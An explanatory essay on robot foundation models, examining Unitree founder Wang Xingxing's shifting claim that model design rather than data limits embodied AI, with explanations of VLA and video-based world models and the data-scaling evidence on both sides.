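# Wang Xingxing's argument that model architecture, not data, limits embodied AI

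## How robot foundation models turn data into action

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body. In August 2025, Wang Xingxing told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that researchers in this field worry too much about data and too little about their models. He called the dominant design, the vision-language-action model, simplistic. Wang is the founder, chief executive and chief technology officer of Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou. He started it in 2016, at 26, and moved from robot dogs to humanoids (Campbell, 2026, *The Robots Cometh*). Its humanoids danced at the Spring Festival Gala on Chinese state television in 2025, and the company raised $900 million when it listed in Shanghai in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*). Wang's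 keynote on large models, algorithms and data was unexpected because the public knows Unitree for its hardware. He had long presented hardware as the company's strength, and many people had concluded that it was not investing seriously in AI, as KrASIA's *Unitree's founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics* explains. Wang replied that Unitree's model team is large, though smaller than those of the big AI firms.

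Wang's complaint concerns robot foundation models, large models that engineers train on broad data so that a single model can control a robot in many tasks. Earlier robot learning produced a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the newer approach to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that gave the vision-language-action model, or VLA, its name.

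### A cup, picked up by a VLA

Suppose a robot arm stands over a table and someone types "pick up the cup". The VLA receives images from one or more cameras, the typed instruction and the current positions of the arm's joints. The images and words go into a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures paired with text from the web. The design relies on this earlier training because a robotics laboratory can film only a limited number of cups. The web has captioned pictures of cups in many shapes, so the network has already learned to associate the word with how cups look.

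At this stage the model still has no output that could move an arm, and engineers have added one in several ways. RT-2 divides each dimension of movement into bins and gives every bin a text token, so the model generates a motion much as it would a sentence. According to Kadam and Parsa, the current default in the leading systems is flow matching, in which an extra set of weights, the action expert, starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several steps until they form a smooth motion. Either way, the output is usually a chunk, a short run of future commands for the joints and the gripper. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoids, computes 16 commands in about 64 milliseconds and sends them out at 120 a second, so a chunk lasts just over an eighth of a second. Then the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats until the cup is off the table.

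Some VLAs turn a request into a more specific instruction before computing the robot's motion. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that first turns a broad request such as "put away the dishes" into a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then computes the chunk of actions from the subtask, the images and the robot's own position. The original request affects the motion only through the subtask.

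Training consists mostly of imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, over and over, while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the commands. These recordings are teleoperation data. Engineers then adjust the network to

maximize Σ log π(actions | observation, instruction)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the actions the person actually took, given what the sensors recorded and what the instruction was. The sum runs over every moment of every demonstration. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the cup leaves the table. A model scores well by matching the operator's commands at each recorded moment, and the hope is that a robot which does this well enough will also finish the task.

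A robot's errors can compound when it acts on its own output. If the gripper ends a chunk a few millimetres too far to the left, the next image shows the cup from a position that the demonstrations don't cover, so the next command is likely to be a little worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on states that the expert visited, which training reduces, from the error along the robot's own path, which determines whether the robot picks up the cup.

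How far the two can drift apart depends on whether the outputs are discrete or continuous. With discrete outputs, such as words or chess moves, the gap grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous commands it can grow exponentially if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. In their simulation of a system designed to be hard in this way, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands. Diffusion policies, which like flow matching build a motion out of noise, did better than plain imitation, and executing the commands in chunks of four or eight improved the result further.

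Those remedies change the model, but the same paper also describes one that changes the data. If the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, plain imitation keeps the error small, even for systems that would be unstable without control. The theory thus gives some support to both sides of Wang's dispute, and arguably a little more to the side he criticizes.

### The same cup by way of video

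*LaLa-World* (2026) points out that a person who wants to move a cup can imagine the movement and where the cup will end up, whereas an ordinary VLA predicts only actions. The alternative starts from a world model, which takes an action or an instruction and predicts how the scene will change, often as video. From the current image and the words "pick up the cup", it generates a short video of the gripper closing on the cup and lifting it.

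A film does not move an arm. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, stress that a world model is not by itself a policy, and that something has to turn its predictions into commands. In the simplest arrangement this is an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at the present image and the predicted ones and works out which commands would carry the robot from one to the next. The procedure has two steps:

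frames ~ p(frames | current image, instruction)

actions ~ q(actions | current image, frames)

UniPi, a 2023 system, worked this way. Wang said in his speech that Unitree had tried the idea in 2024, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*.

With this division, the video half can train on ordinary footage, and only the inverse dynamics half needs recordings that include robot commands. But errors in the generated video carry over into the commands. If the generated fingers pass through the handle of the cup, the inverse dynamics half will output commands for a motion that a real gripper cannot make. Generating full video also takes a lot of computing, which can delay commands that a moving arm needs quickly.

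A world action model, or WAM, learns the two steps together. It fits a single joint distribution,

p(frames, actions | current image, instruction)

to recordings that contain both. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, built one called LingBot-VA. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a wide stream for video and a much narrower one for actions, and it pairs each compressed frame with four commands. For the cup, it would predict the next few frames, decode the commands that fit them and let the arm carry these out. Real camera images then take the place of the predicted ones before the next round, so a wrong guess about where the cup went does not persist. To save time, Li and colleagues stop the video generation early and decode the commands from frames that are still noisy, on the reasoning that control depends on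 the broad structure of a scene and not on every pixel. Wang had made much the same point in Beijing: the video only has to be good enough to drive the robot. Speed remains a difficulty all the same. DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters, reaches about seven control cycles a second, and that after its developers had made it 38 times faster.

Researchers have not settled how much a WAM must predict. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but outputs only actions when it runs. Zhang and colleagues define a WAM by the coupling of prediction and action "during inference", that is, while the robot is working, but their list of types includes models that discard the video branch after training. Such a model takes in images and words and outputs commands, just as a VLA does. The boundary is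 thin because summing the joint distribution over all possible frames leaves π(actions | current image, instruction), which is the VLA's policy. The two designs do the same job but differ in what engineers train them to learn.

### The data pyramid

Both designs need examples, whose sources differ widely in price. Chen Jianyu, founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Robotera, spoke in 2025 of a "data pyramid", an image Nvidia also used for GR00T N1. The base is cheap, plentiful material that has little to do with any particular robot, and the top is scarce, expensive recordings of the robot itself. *Survey of Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the main public datasets, including the examples below. A trajectory is the recording of one attempt at a task.

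| Source | What more of it costs | Examples of quantity | Closeness to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator's time and a robot's time for every hour recorded | AgiBot World: over 1 million trajectories, 2,976 hours; DROID: 76,000 trajectories, 350 hours | A real robot in a real room, with its commands |
| Simulation | Building the scenes, then computing time | RoboCasa: over 100,000 trajectories | Commands included, but the physics is approximate |
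| Film of people | A camera and someone to wear or hold it | Ego4D: 3,670 hours | Real objects and real physics, but human hands and no robot commands |
| Internet video | Very little, since it already exists | HowTo100M: 136 million clips | Any viewpoint and any subject, no robot commands |

Simulation and video sit in the middle of the pyramid, and it is hard to say which is closer to the robot. Simulation supplies the commands that video lacks, but video shows friction and soft objects, which simulators render poorly. Some newer data does not clearly fit any layer. GR00T N1 was trained partly on about 300,000 "neural trajectories" generated by a video model, and Physical Intelligence's later models learn from their robots' own attempts, including failures.

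In practice, companies mix the layers. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Yet only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase showed mobile robots doing housework, and these came from about 400 hours of data. The rest came from other robots, related laboratory tasks and the web.

The choice of model also determines which layers of data are usable. The imitation formula needs an action in every example, and internet video has no action labels. A VLA therefore learns from the web mainly through captions and questions about pictures, whereas a video model can train on the footage directly. One way around this is LAPA, a 2024 VLA that first learns "latent actions" from unlabelled video, each a compact code for what changed between two frames. A small decoder later translates the codes into real commands. But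 a lab that uses only the plain imitation formula will be short of training data even when plenty of video is available.

### What "the model" can mean

When Wang says the models are the problem, he could mean the network architecture, the training objective or the pretraining source. People in the field use "the model" for all three, and what would count as evidence for his claim depends on which he means.

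Architecture is how the network is arranged. In π0.5 one network does everything, while in GR00T N1 a slow vision-language model feeds a fast action module. Commands may be output as tokens or generated by flow matching. The objective is the quantity that training improves, which can be the imitation formula alone or that formula plus the error on predicted frames. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for teaching robots to walk, dance and balance, the objective is a reward that the robot earns by trial and error. The pretraining source is what the network learns from before it trains on robot data. VLAs use captioned images, and most WAMs use video.

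Existing systems show that these can vary separately. Cosmos Policy turns a video model into a robot policy without changing its architecture. Its developers write actions into the slots that would otherwise hold compressed frames, then train the model further. VLA-JEPA, which Kadam and Parsa count among the VLAs, adds predicting future frames in compressed form to its objective. Most new models, however, change several things at once, including the robot data, and Kadam and Parsa warn that this makes many reported gains hard to attribute. They cite SimVLA, a deliberately minimal design with half a billion parameters that matched far larger models under a standardized training recipe.

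In KrASIA's report, Wang used the word "architecture", but the video-based models he prefers differ from VLAs less in architecture than in training objective and pretraining data. LingBot-VA and DreamZero, two such models, are transformers, and so is the VLA π0.5. A lab that replaces a VLA with a video-based model therefore changes its pretraining data along with its model.

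## What Wang claimed, and how his position changed

Wang gave his speech on August 9, 2025, under the title "Opportunities and Challenges in Scaling the Robotics Industry". Most of it concerned Unitree's products. The part about AI is short, but together with what he told reporters at the time it amounts to roughly this argument:

1. Robot hardware, including dexterous hands, is already good enough for useful work.
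2. Robots nevertheless do very little useful work.
3. So what holds them back is AI, which means the models, the data or both.
4. Companies often have data that their models cannot use well.
5. Therefore the main problem is the models and not the data.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which comes from Zhang (2025), in *The $7 Trillion Question*. If that step is true, a company that collects more data for the same model gets little for its money, and Wang did call such collection inefficient. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this step alone, because a company can have both a poor model and too little data. Wang partly addressed this problem by conjecturing, as KrASIA reports, that a well-designed model might perform well with only a limited amount of high-quality data.

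Wang said existing models were not good enough and not unified enough. By "unified" he seems to have meant that laboratories should have a common design to build on, which robotics lacks. He compared the field to language AI one to three years before ChatGPT, when the direction was clear but nobody had reached the goal.

### "Foolproof" or "dumb"

Wang called the VLA architecture 傻瓜式 (*shaguashi*), which joins the Chinese for "fool" to a suffix meaning "style". A point-and-shoot camera is a "fool camera" in Chinese, and a *shaguashi* appliance is one that anybody can use without instructions. The word is often a compliment for a product, but it is a criticism of a research design, though milder than "stupid". English translations include "foolproof", which conveys the ease of use but not the criticism, and KrASIA's "relatively dumb", which conveys only the criticism. Geopolitechs's "simplistic"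 is probably the closest.

Wang objected to the VLA design largely because it needs so much data. According to KrASIA, VLAs need vast, high-quality datasets to work in the real world, and companies have tried to meet that need with more robot recordings and more simulation. Wang thought this effort was misplaced, so his criticism of the architecture overlapped with his criticism of the industry's priorities.

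Wang also did not think that adding reinforcement learning (RL) to a VLA would be enough. The English text in Geopolitechs has him say this about "AI training", which makes little sense because a VLA is already a trained AI model. "AI" is probably a mistake for "RL", which is how Zhang reports it. Unitree was itself still experimenting with further training on top of VLAs, the method he was criticizing.

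Wang preferred to control robots through generated video, which he thought might reach a good result in training sooner than a VLA. According to Zhang, Google DeepMind's newly released world model, Genie 3, strengthened Wang's conviction.

Wang acknowledged that computing was a drawback. A robot runs on a battery and has little room for processors, and he put the peak power available for computing at about 100 watts. He proposed using nearby servers instead, in the factory or residential district, so that commands would not arrive late.

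### Reinforcement learning that starts over

Wang also criticized RL itself in the speech. He said that further training of a language model builds on its earlier training, whereas a robot that learns by RL starts from scratch with each new task. He described this as a missing scaling law.

A scaling law is usually a regular curve that relates a model's performance to the data or computing used to train it. Wang's point is closer to an economy of scale. If a model learns every skill from scratch, the hundredth takes as much training as the first. He wants the model to learn most of what it needs for the hundredth skill from the other ninety-nine, so that it needs little further training.

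Unitree's own shows illustrate the problem. For the 2025 gala, 16 robots learned a fixed dance from motion data that engineers had collected, and nobody could interrupt it once the music had started. Wang called this an older generation of technology. The robots that fought in competitions later that year could combine 15 to 20 motion sequences in random order and absorb blows between them. Zhang presents the need to retrain for each new dance as a weakness of VLAs, but Wang described retraining from scratch as a problem of RL in the speech, so this need should not count as evidence against VLAs.

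He described a partial remedy in March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. According to Sina's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026), an edited Chinese text of the speech, Unitree had used a pretrained whole-body RL model for that year's gala instead of training each routine separately. Wang had reviewed about a hundred kung fu movements and kept a few dozen, including drunken boxing and nunchucks. With the new model, a robot could stop in the middle of one movement, steady itself and go straight into another. Under the older method, which used a separate policy for each movement, a robot that stopped halfway was liable to fall over. The pretrained model also made the routines easier to debug and to move between different robots.

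Wang said that many of the core problems of whole-body RL were basically solved, but later in the same speech he listed RL's lack of scale effects among the remaining obstacles. He said developers often train a policy for one motion, throw the data away, and then train again for the next. He would like them to feed all the data back into a single model. The two remarks are compatible if the pretrained model handles combinations of familiar movements well but still gives limited help with new ones.

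It is also a model of movement, not work. Wang regards movement as the precondition for work, and he expects robots to master it first because ants, mice and dogs move very well without highly developed brains. But that doesn't mean work will come soon after. Five months later he said that Unitree's robots could do some simple assembly, though more slowly than people, and that they still needed retraining for each new task.

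### From Shanghai to GTC

Wang qualified his claim about data within five weeks. At the Inclusion Bund Conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that "both data and models are core problems for robotics". He explained that he had never meant data was unimportant, only that the industry paid a lot of attention to data and less to models. TMTPost's *AI Has the Power to Transform Robotics* (2025) treats this as a change of mind, but Wang presented it as a clarification.

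Each description has some support in the August speech. In Geopolitechs' translation, Wang says "The issue isn't data but models", which is a claim about what limits robots. He then says that the industry focuses too much on data quality and not enough on architecture, which is a claim about the industry's attention. His explanation in Shanghai fits the second claim and drops the first without saying so. But the first had already spread. Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Lang Xianpeng, who runs autonomous driving at the carmaker Li Auto, was still answering it by arguing that large-scale real-world data matters more than architecture.

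By the time of GTC, Wang had turned the complaint into a list of three hurdles, the last of which was RL that accumulates. Another was the expressive power of models, meaning the range of actions a model can represent. Many models could produce basic movements but not arbitrary or more complex ones in real time, and a robot cannot perform an action well if its model cannot represent it. He wanted better perception and better encoders and decoders, the parts of a network that turn sensor readings into an internal code and that code into an output. Of everything he said about models, this comes closest to a complaint about architecture in the strict sense.

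The remaining problem was the use of varied data. Wang said that robot data is scarce, unlike the text that language models train on, but he took this as a reason to change the training. In his view, a model that works only after training on enormous amounts of real-robot data is using that data badly. He thought developers should first train the base model on internet video and simulation, and get more out of the robot recordings they have. He said that even 10,000 robots and 10,000 people collecting data might not produce good results, because the recordings would differ in quality and the robots would differ in hardware and sensors.

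The same speech contains some evidence that robot data matters. Wang said Unitree's robots came close to 100% success at picking up single parts, or at simple actions with one or two parts, after training on the job. Their success rate was not especially high when they assembled joint modules, which have many parts and take many steps. So robot data does improve reliability, at least on a narrow task. He also recommended Unitree's new system for controlling the robot's whole body remotely, calling it especially suitable for collecting data on a large scale. Perhaps he saw no conflict, since a company can reduce its dependence on robot data and still want a good way to gather it.

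His reason for preferring world models had also changed. In August 2025 he cited faster convergence. At GTC he said they had a higher ceiling, because such models can draw on the video and text already on the internet instead of relying on what a company records for itself. This argument for choosing a model is based on the data available to it, and would be much weaker if real-robot recordings were plentiful.

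### Back in Beijing, August 2026

On August 20, 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, Wang returned to the World Robot Conference and gave data a much larger role. In Sina's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026), which carries a transcript by NetEase, he says there is as much AI as there is data, especially good data. In the edited text in Leiphone's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026), which is a little softer, he says the amount of good data "largely" determines what AI can do. Both versions are hard to reconcile with his blunt statement a year earlier.

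Wang said most of the data should be pretraining data from the internet (Leiphone's version also includes data from people), with some real-robot data added so that the model matches the physical world. He called both kinds indispensable but thought the pretraining data was probably more important. Unitree was collecting data itself and with other companies.

But Wang presented generalization, rather than data, as the main bottleneck. A robot generalizes when it succeeds with objects, rooms or tasks outside its training data. He said many models succeed nearly every time after enough data collection and training in one fixed setting, but the success rate drops sharply if someone changes the object or the surroundings a little. He said the failure comes in the last few centimetres or even millimetres, when the arm has moved in the right direction and the hand has almost closed on the object,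 but the robot can't correct the small remaining error.

He said this was because a model's inputs and outputs do not match the real robot closely enough. A language model receives and produces digital codes, so nothing gets lost on the way in or out, but a robot's sensors and motors introduce some error every time.

This explains why robots miss, but not quite why they miss more often in a new room. The sensors and motors are just as imperfect in the familiar setting, where Wang says success is close to 100%. Training there must have taught the model to compensate for the errors, and that compensation fails to carry over to the new room. A lab could try to fix this with a model that corrects itself better or with demonstrations from more places, so the diagnosis doesn't show whether the model or the data is at fault. It also somewhat weakens the first step of the 2025 argument, because Wang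 mentioned touch among the things that go wrong at the end of a grasp, and better touch may require better hands.

In both Chinese texts, he also says that Unitree began building world models from video generation in early 2020, put the work aside after disappointing results at the end of that year, and returned to it in earnest in 2025. His 2025 speech had dated the experiment to 2024, but on either account Unitree had once set aside the approach he was recommending.

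In the speech, Wang made a new proposal, which he called the self-evolution of robots. An AI model would search the research literature, write control code and test it in simulation and then on real robots. People and AI would score the results and return the scores to the model that wrote the code. Leiphone lists four supports for the scheme: stronger base models, more varied data at scale, more feedback from real robots, and an accumulation of skills. Wang had long wanted RL to accumulate skills, and two of the other three supports are kinds of data. Unitree was still doing preliminary research on the system.

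### The 80/80 test and its dates

Wang measures progress by how close robots are to a "ChatGPT moment." In August 2025 he gave the example of a robot that enters an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, takes someone a bottle of water or tidies up. By March 2026 he had defined the moment as the point when a robot, given only spoken or written instructions, can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings.

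The new test is much harder to pass with a single good demonstration. Even so, a robot that met it exactly and failed everywhere else would complete only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks overall. Wang has not said which tasks the test includes or how different a room must be to count as unfamiliar. The test also leaves out speed, although he gave robots' low efficiency as one of the main reasons Unitree had not deployed them widely.

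| Occasion | If things go fast | If they go slowly | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Robot Conference speech, August 2025 | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | 2026–2030 | Geopolitechs |
| Interview with 36Kr, August 2025 | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | 2027–2030 | KrASIA |
| GTC, March 2026 | 1–2 or 2–3 years | No figure | 2027–2029 | Sina |
| World Robot Conference speech, August 2026 | 2–3 years | 5 or even 10 years | 2028–2036 | Sina |

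Between the two Beijing speeches, Wang's earliest date moved two years later and his latest date six years later. The harder 80/80 standard may explain some of this, but he had already adopted it in March 2026, when his most hopeful estimate was a year or two. In August he introduced the forecast with the words "I hope".

### A strong reading and a weak one

Wang's statements can be read as two different claims. The strong claim is that data is not the limit, because with present model designs more real-robot data hardly improves a robot's performance, and only a change of design will help. The weak claim, which is about data efficiency, is that a better design would need less real-robot data to reach any given level of performance. The weak claim can be true even if more data improves every model.

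The strong reading of Wang's argument rests almost entirely on two statements he made in August 2025. He said that the issue is models, not data, and that companies have data their models can't use. When he discussed 10,000 robots in the GTC speech, the reasons he gave were uneven quality and mismatched hardware. Those are faults in the data that a company could fix without changing its model, so the example doesn't support the strong reading.

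Much more of what Wang has said fits the weak reading. In 2025 he suggested that a good model might manage with limited data, at GTC he called for getting more out of each robot recording, and he wants to reuse what RL now discards. His preference for world models also fits, since they can learn from video that already exists. The Shanghai statement is compatible with the weak reading, but it is a complaint about where the industry puts its attention and gives no estimate of how much data a better model would save. The August 2026 speech rules out the strong reading, at least as Wang's current view, but leaves room for the weak one, because most of the data he asked for does not come from robots. However, the weak reading assumes that robot data is scarce, since a model that needs less of it has a great advantage only while that is true.

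## The first premise: the data shortage is overstated

Wang's later statements fit the weaker version of this premise, that a better model would need less real-robot data.

### How a better model shrinks a shortage

The error of a language model falls roughly as a power of the amount of text it trains on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, includes a table of studies that look for similar laws in robotics. Suppose that a robot's error follows the same kind of rule:

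error = A × D^(−β)

D is the number of hours of data, A is a constant that sets the overall level, and the exponent β determines how fast the error falls. To halve its error, a laboratory must multiply its data by 2^(1/β). A hypothetical laboratory with 10,000 hours would need 32 times as much data, or 320,000 hours, if β were 0.2. If β were 0.4, it would need about 5.7 times as much, or about 57,000 hours.

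Suppose two laboratories each have 10,000 hours of data and their robots drop the cup equally often, but the first laboratory's model has β = 0.2 and the second's has β = 0.4. To halve the number of dropped cups, the first needs 310,000 more hours and the second needs 47,000. The first laboratory can say that it has too little data or that its model learns too little from each hour. Both are correct descriptions of the same failure, because whether an amount of data is enough depends on the model and the target.

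In these terms, the strong reading means that β is close to zero for present models, or that their error has reached a floor that more data cannot lower. The weak reading means that some other design has a larger β or a smaller A. A smaller A reduces the data needed by the same factor at every level of performance, whereas a larger β reduces it by a greater factor as the target error falls. At β = 0.2, halving A cuts the data needed by a factor of 32.

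A fair test would train two designs on the same increasing amounts of robot data and compare their scaling curves. One 2025 study in the survey's table comes fairly close. It examined the pretraining of imitation policies and world models and found power laws whose coefficients depended on the task, the architecture and how the model divides its data into tokens. So design does change the curve, as the weak reading requires. But the study measured pretraining loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete a physical task.

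### Ten thousand robots

Wang himself supports the premise with the example of 10,000 robots and 10,000 operators, whose recordings might be too uneven to give good results.

Other companies have met this problem on a smaller scale. Liu Dong, chief executive of XYZ Embodied AI, tried to train on more than 200,000 pieces of data from over 20 brands of robot. According to Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), the raw data was unusable until the company built a platform that put all camera views and joint readings into one format. Even robots of the same model can differ noticeably between production batches.

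The developer Robbyant collected about 90,000 hours of data on 20 kinds of robot for its model LingBot-VLA 2.0, but had to discard all but 50,000. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Foundation to Application* that the filters removed jerky recordings and those in which almost nothing moved for more than 95% of the time. People then checked that the recorded joint positions matched the video. The team also discarded half of its 20,000 hours of first-person film of people at work.

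An hour of data also seems more useful for the robot that recorded it. When Robbyant tested an earlier version of its model against rivals, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 did about as well as π0.5 on one robot, the Galaxea R1 Pro, and clearly worse on the other three. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the Galaxea result to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T's pretraining.

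All of this supports Wang's example, but the remedies were common formats, filters and checks, not new models. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) describes a similar experience with another robot foundation model. Its developers write that people naturally blame the model when a robot's actions are inaccurate, but that one of their hardest lessons came from the whole chain of hardware, data collection, training and deployment. Some of the failures that Wang attributes to models may therefore start in the recordings.

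### The data-first replies

Lang Xianpeng of Li Auto, who puts real-world data ahead of architecture, answered Wang by name in a post on December 10, 2025. He argued that an architecture matters less than how well it fits the whole embodied system. As evidence, he said two months of results since the release of Li Auto's own driving VLA had proved it was the best current solution for autonomous driving. Pandaily adds that a data loop of millions of vehicles supported the VLA. Lang was defending his own company's product, and he expects the same model to serve the company's future "automotive robots".

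Cars are also an unusually favourable case. Customers drive the cars they buy, so the company can gather recordings without paying operators. The model has to control little more than steering, acceleration and braking, and the car normally touches only the road. One of the humanoids in Robbyant's dataset has 32 degrees of freedom, and a humanoid must touch things to be useful. Lang's results are good evidence that a VLA can work where data is plentiful, but Wang is complaining about a field where it isn't.

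Huang Qingqiu makes a more general argument. He led AI for autonomous driving at Huawei and is now chief technology officer of Morphi Robot, known in Chinese as Moqi. In an August 2026 interview, which Cheng, in *Former Huawei AI lead says data quality matters more than model architecture*, presents in English, he doesn't mention Wang. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The number of parameters sets the ceiling on what a model can do.
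2. Most improvements in architecture only make a model absorb data more efficiently.
3. A company can make up for low efficiency with more data and longer training.
4. Good robot data is still scarce.
5. Therefore data engineering should come before new architectures.

In his second step, Huang concedes most of the weak reading. The remaining dispute is over how much the third step would cost. In the illustrative example, a laboratory that keeps the slower model needs another 263,000 hours of data to match the faster one. If those hours are cheap to collect, Huang is right not to worry. But his fourth step is in tension with his conclusion, because an efficient model is valuable when data is scarce. His argument works only if the scarcity can end fairly soon.

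Huang plans to end the shortage through Morphi, which hires cleaners in hotels and apartment buildings to wear lightweight recording devices. Morphi then filters, classifies and labels the recordings, trains and evaluates the model, and collects more data wherever the results are poor. He thinks teleoperation is useful for quick demonstrations but offers limited generalization. He has a stake in this argument, since Morphi had just raised more than a billion yuan (about $148 million) and has built its strategy around data. He isn't defending the VLA, though, and regards both VLAs and world models as tools for a particular stage.

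Wang's own interest is less clear. He told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose article KrASIA translated, that world-class technology doesn't require the most money or the biggest team. That belief is convenient for Unitree, whose model team is smaller than those of the big AI firms. But Unitree also sells robots to developers, some of whom use them to collect data, so playing down data does little to help its sales.

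Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, reached his position independently. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), his editorial in *Science Robotics*, appeared 18 days after Wang's speech, but he had been giving versions of it as a talk since April 2024 and does not mention Wang. He thinks the shortage is enormous and that neither of the usual substitutes will make it up. Simulation works for flying, walking and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because contact involves tiny deformations and changing friction that nobody can measure or model accurately enough. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

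Goldberg's objection to internet video applies more directly to Wang, who wants to pretrain on it. To learn finger movements from a film, a system must recover precise 3D motion from a 2D image, and Goldberg does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. A world model avoids part of this difficulty because it can learn to predict the next frames without reconstructing the finger movements in 3D. But the system still has to turn the predicted frames into exact commands, so the problem of precision returns at that stage.

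Goldberg proposes putting robots into commercial use first. He would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", with separate modules for tasks such as motion planning and control that engineers can test, repair and replace one at a time. Robots built this way could be reliable enough to sell, and they would record data while they worked. The data would improve them and let them learn related skills, so more robots would be deployed and record more data. He calls this a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

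Goldberg's position is awkward for both camps. He accepts the data-first side's view that end-to-end learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he argues that a better-designed system has to come first, because without one there will be no working robots to collect the data. The Robot Report notes that the journal also ran a debate among roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich on whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

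### Where the missing hours come from

The 100,000-year figure is the time a person would need to read or view all the text and images that large vision-language models train on. Goldberg took it from a November 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a developer of π0.5. Goldberg compared it with the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of, which held about one year of recordings collected in under a year. He concluded that at that pace, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

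The number measures how much data another kind of model used, not how much a robot needs. It can predict when robot data will reach that amount only if collection never speeds up, and collection has already sped up a great deal. *Physical AI* lists a 2025 model from the company Generalist AI with over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, or about 31 years.

Goldberg's own example shows that hours are a poor measure of robot data. Ambi's machines had gathered 22 years of data in four years, many times more than the teleoperation dataset he started from. But they gathered it by sorting over 100 million packages, which isn't expected to prepare a machine for a different task such as folding towels.

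In a more recent estimate, Yao Maoqing, a senior vice president of the robot maker Agibot, told an industry forum in July 2026 that robots need about 100 million hours of data to succeed at 70 to 80% of attempts at common tasks. He said the leading language models train on 100 trillion tokens, which he equated with 10 billion hours of speech, and that this is more than 10,000 times the amount of embodied data. The conversion is reasonable, since 10,000 tokens an hour is roughly the pace of ordinary talk. But 100 million hours is only 1% of 10 billion, so he can't have derived it from the comparison with language. It looks like a separate judgement by an executive whose company both makes robots and collects data.

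| What the figure refers to | Hours | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind leading language models, read aloud (Gasgoo, quoting Yao) | 10 billion | Conversion from tokens |
| Text and images behind vision-language models (Goldberg) | About 880 million | Conversion from 100,000 years |
| Data needed for 70–80% success (Gasgoo, quoting Yao) | 100 million | Estimate |
| Generalist AI's manipulation data (*Physical AI*) | Over 270,000 | Existing data |
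| LingBot-VLA 2.0's robot data (Wu and colleagues) | 50,000 | Existing data, after filtering |

The retailer JD.com plans to narrow the gap by gathering more than 10 million hours of human video within two years, along with 1 million hours of data from robots, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* The robot data would be 20 times what Robbyant kept and 1% of what Yao says the field needs.

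Most of the fast growth is in data that people record without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, which a person uses like tongs. Recording this way costs less and can be done in many more places. It is close to what Wang now recommends, a large base of cheaper data with some real-robot data on top, but data-first companies are the ones doing it, and they are using VLAs.

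### What more hours have bought

Robbyant ran one of the few direct tests of the strong reading. It trained LingBot-VLA (a separate model from its world action model, LingBot-VA) on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Wu and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and measured the model's success on 25 tasks. Success rose throughout, with "no signs of saturation" at the top end, and the trend was broadly the same on all three robots they used. A VLA of the kind Wang called simplistic therefore kept improving as its real-robot data grew almost sevenfold, which counts heavily against the strong reading, at least up to 20,000 hours.

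On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four robots, LingBot-VLA completed only 16.9% of its attempts, against 13.0% for π0.5 and 7.3% for GR00T N1.6. An attempt counted only if the robot finished every step within three minutes, and each model had first trained on 130 demonstrations of every task. Because success was still rising with more data, the data-first side has a reason to continue, but Wang could reasonably ask how many hours of data it would take to reach 80%.

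In the same experiments, Robbyant kept the data fixed and trained one version of the model to estimate depth as well as actions. This raised the average success rate from 16.2% to 16.9% but lowered the rate on two of the four robots. So a new design doesn't automatically make better use of the data either.

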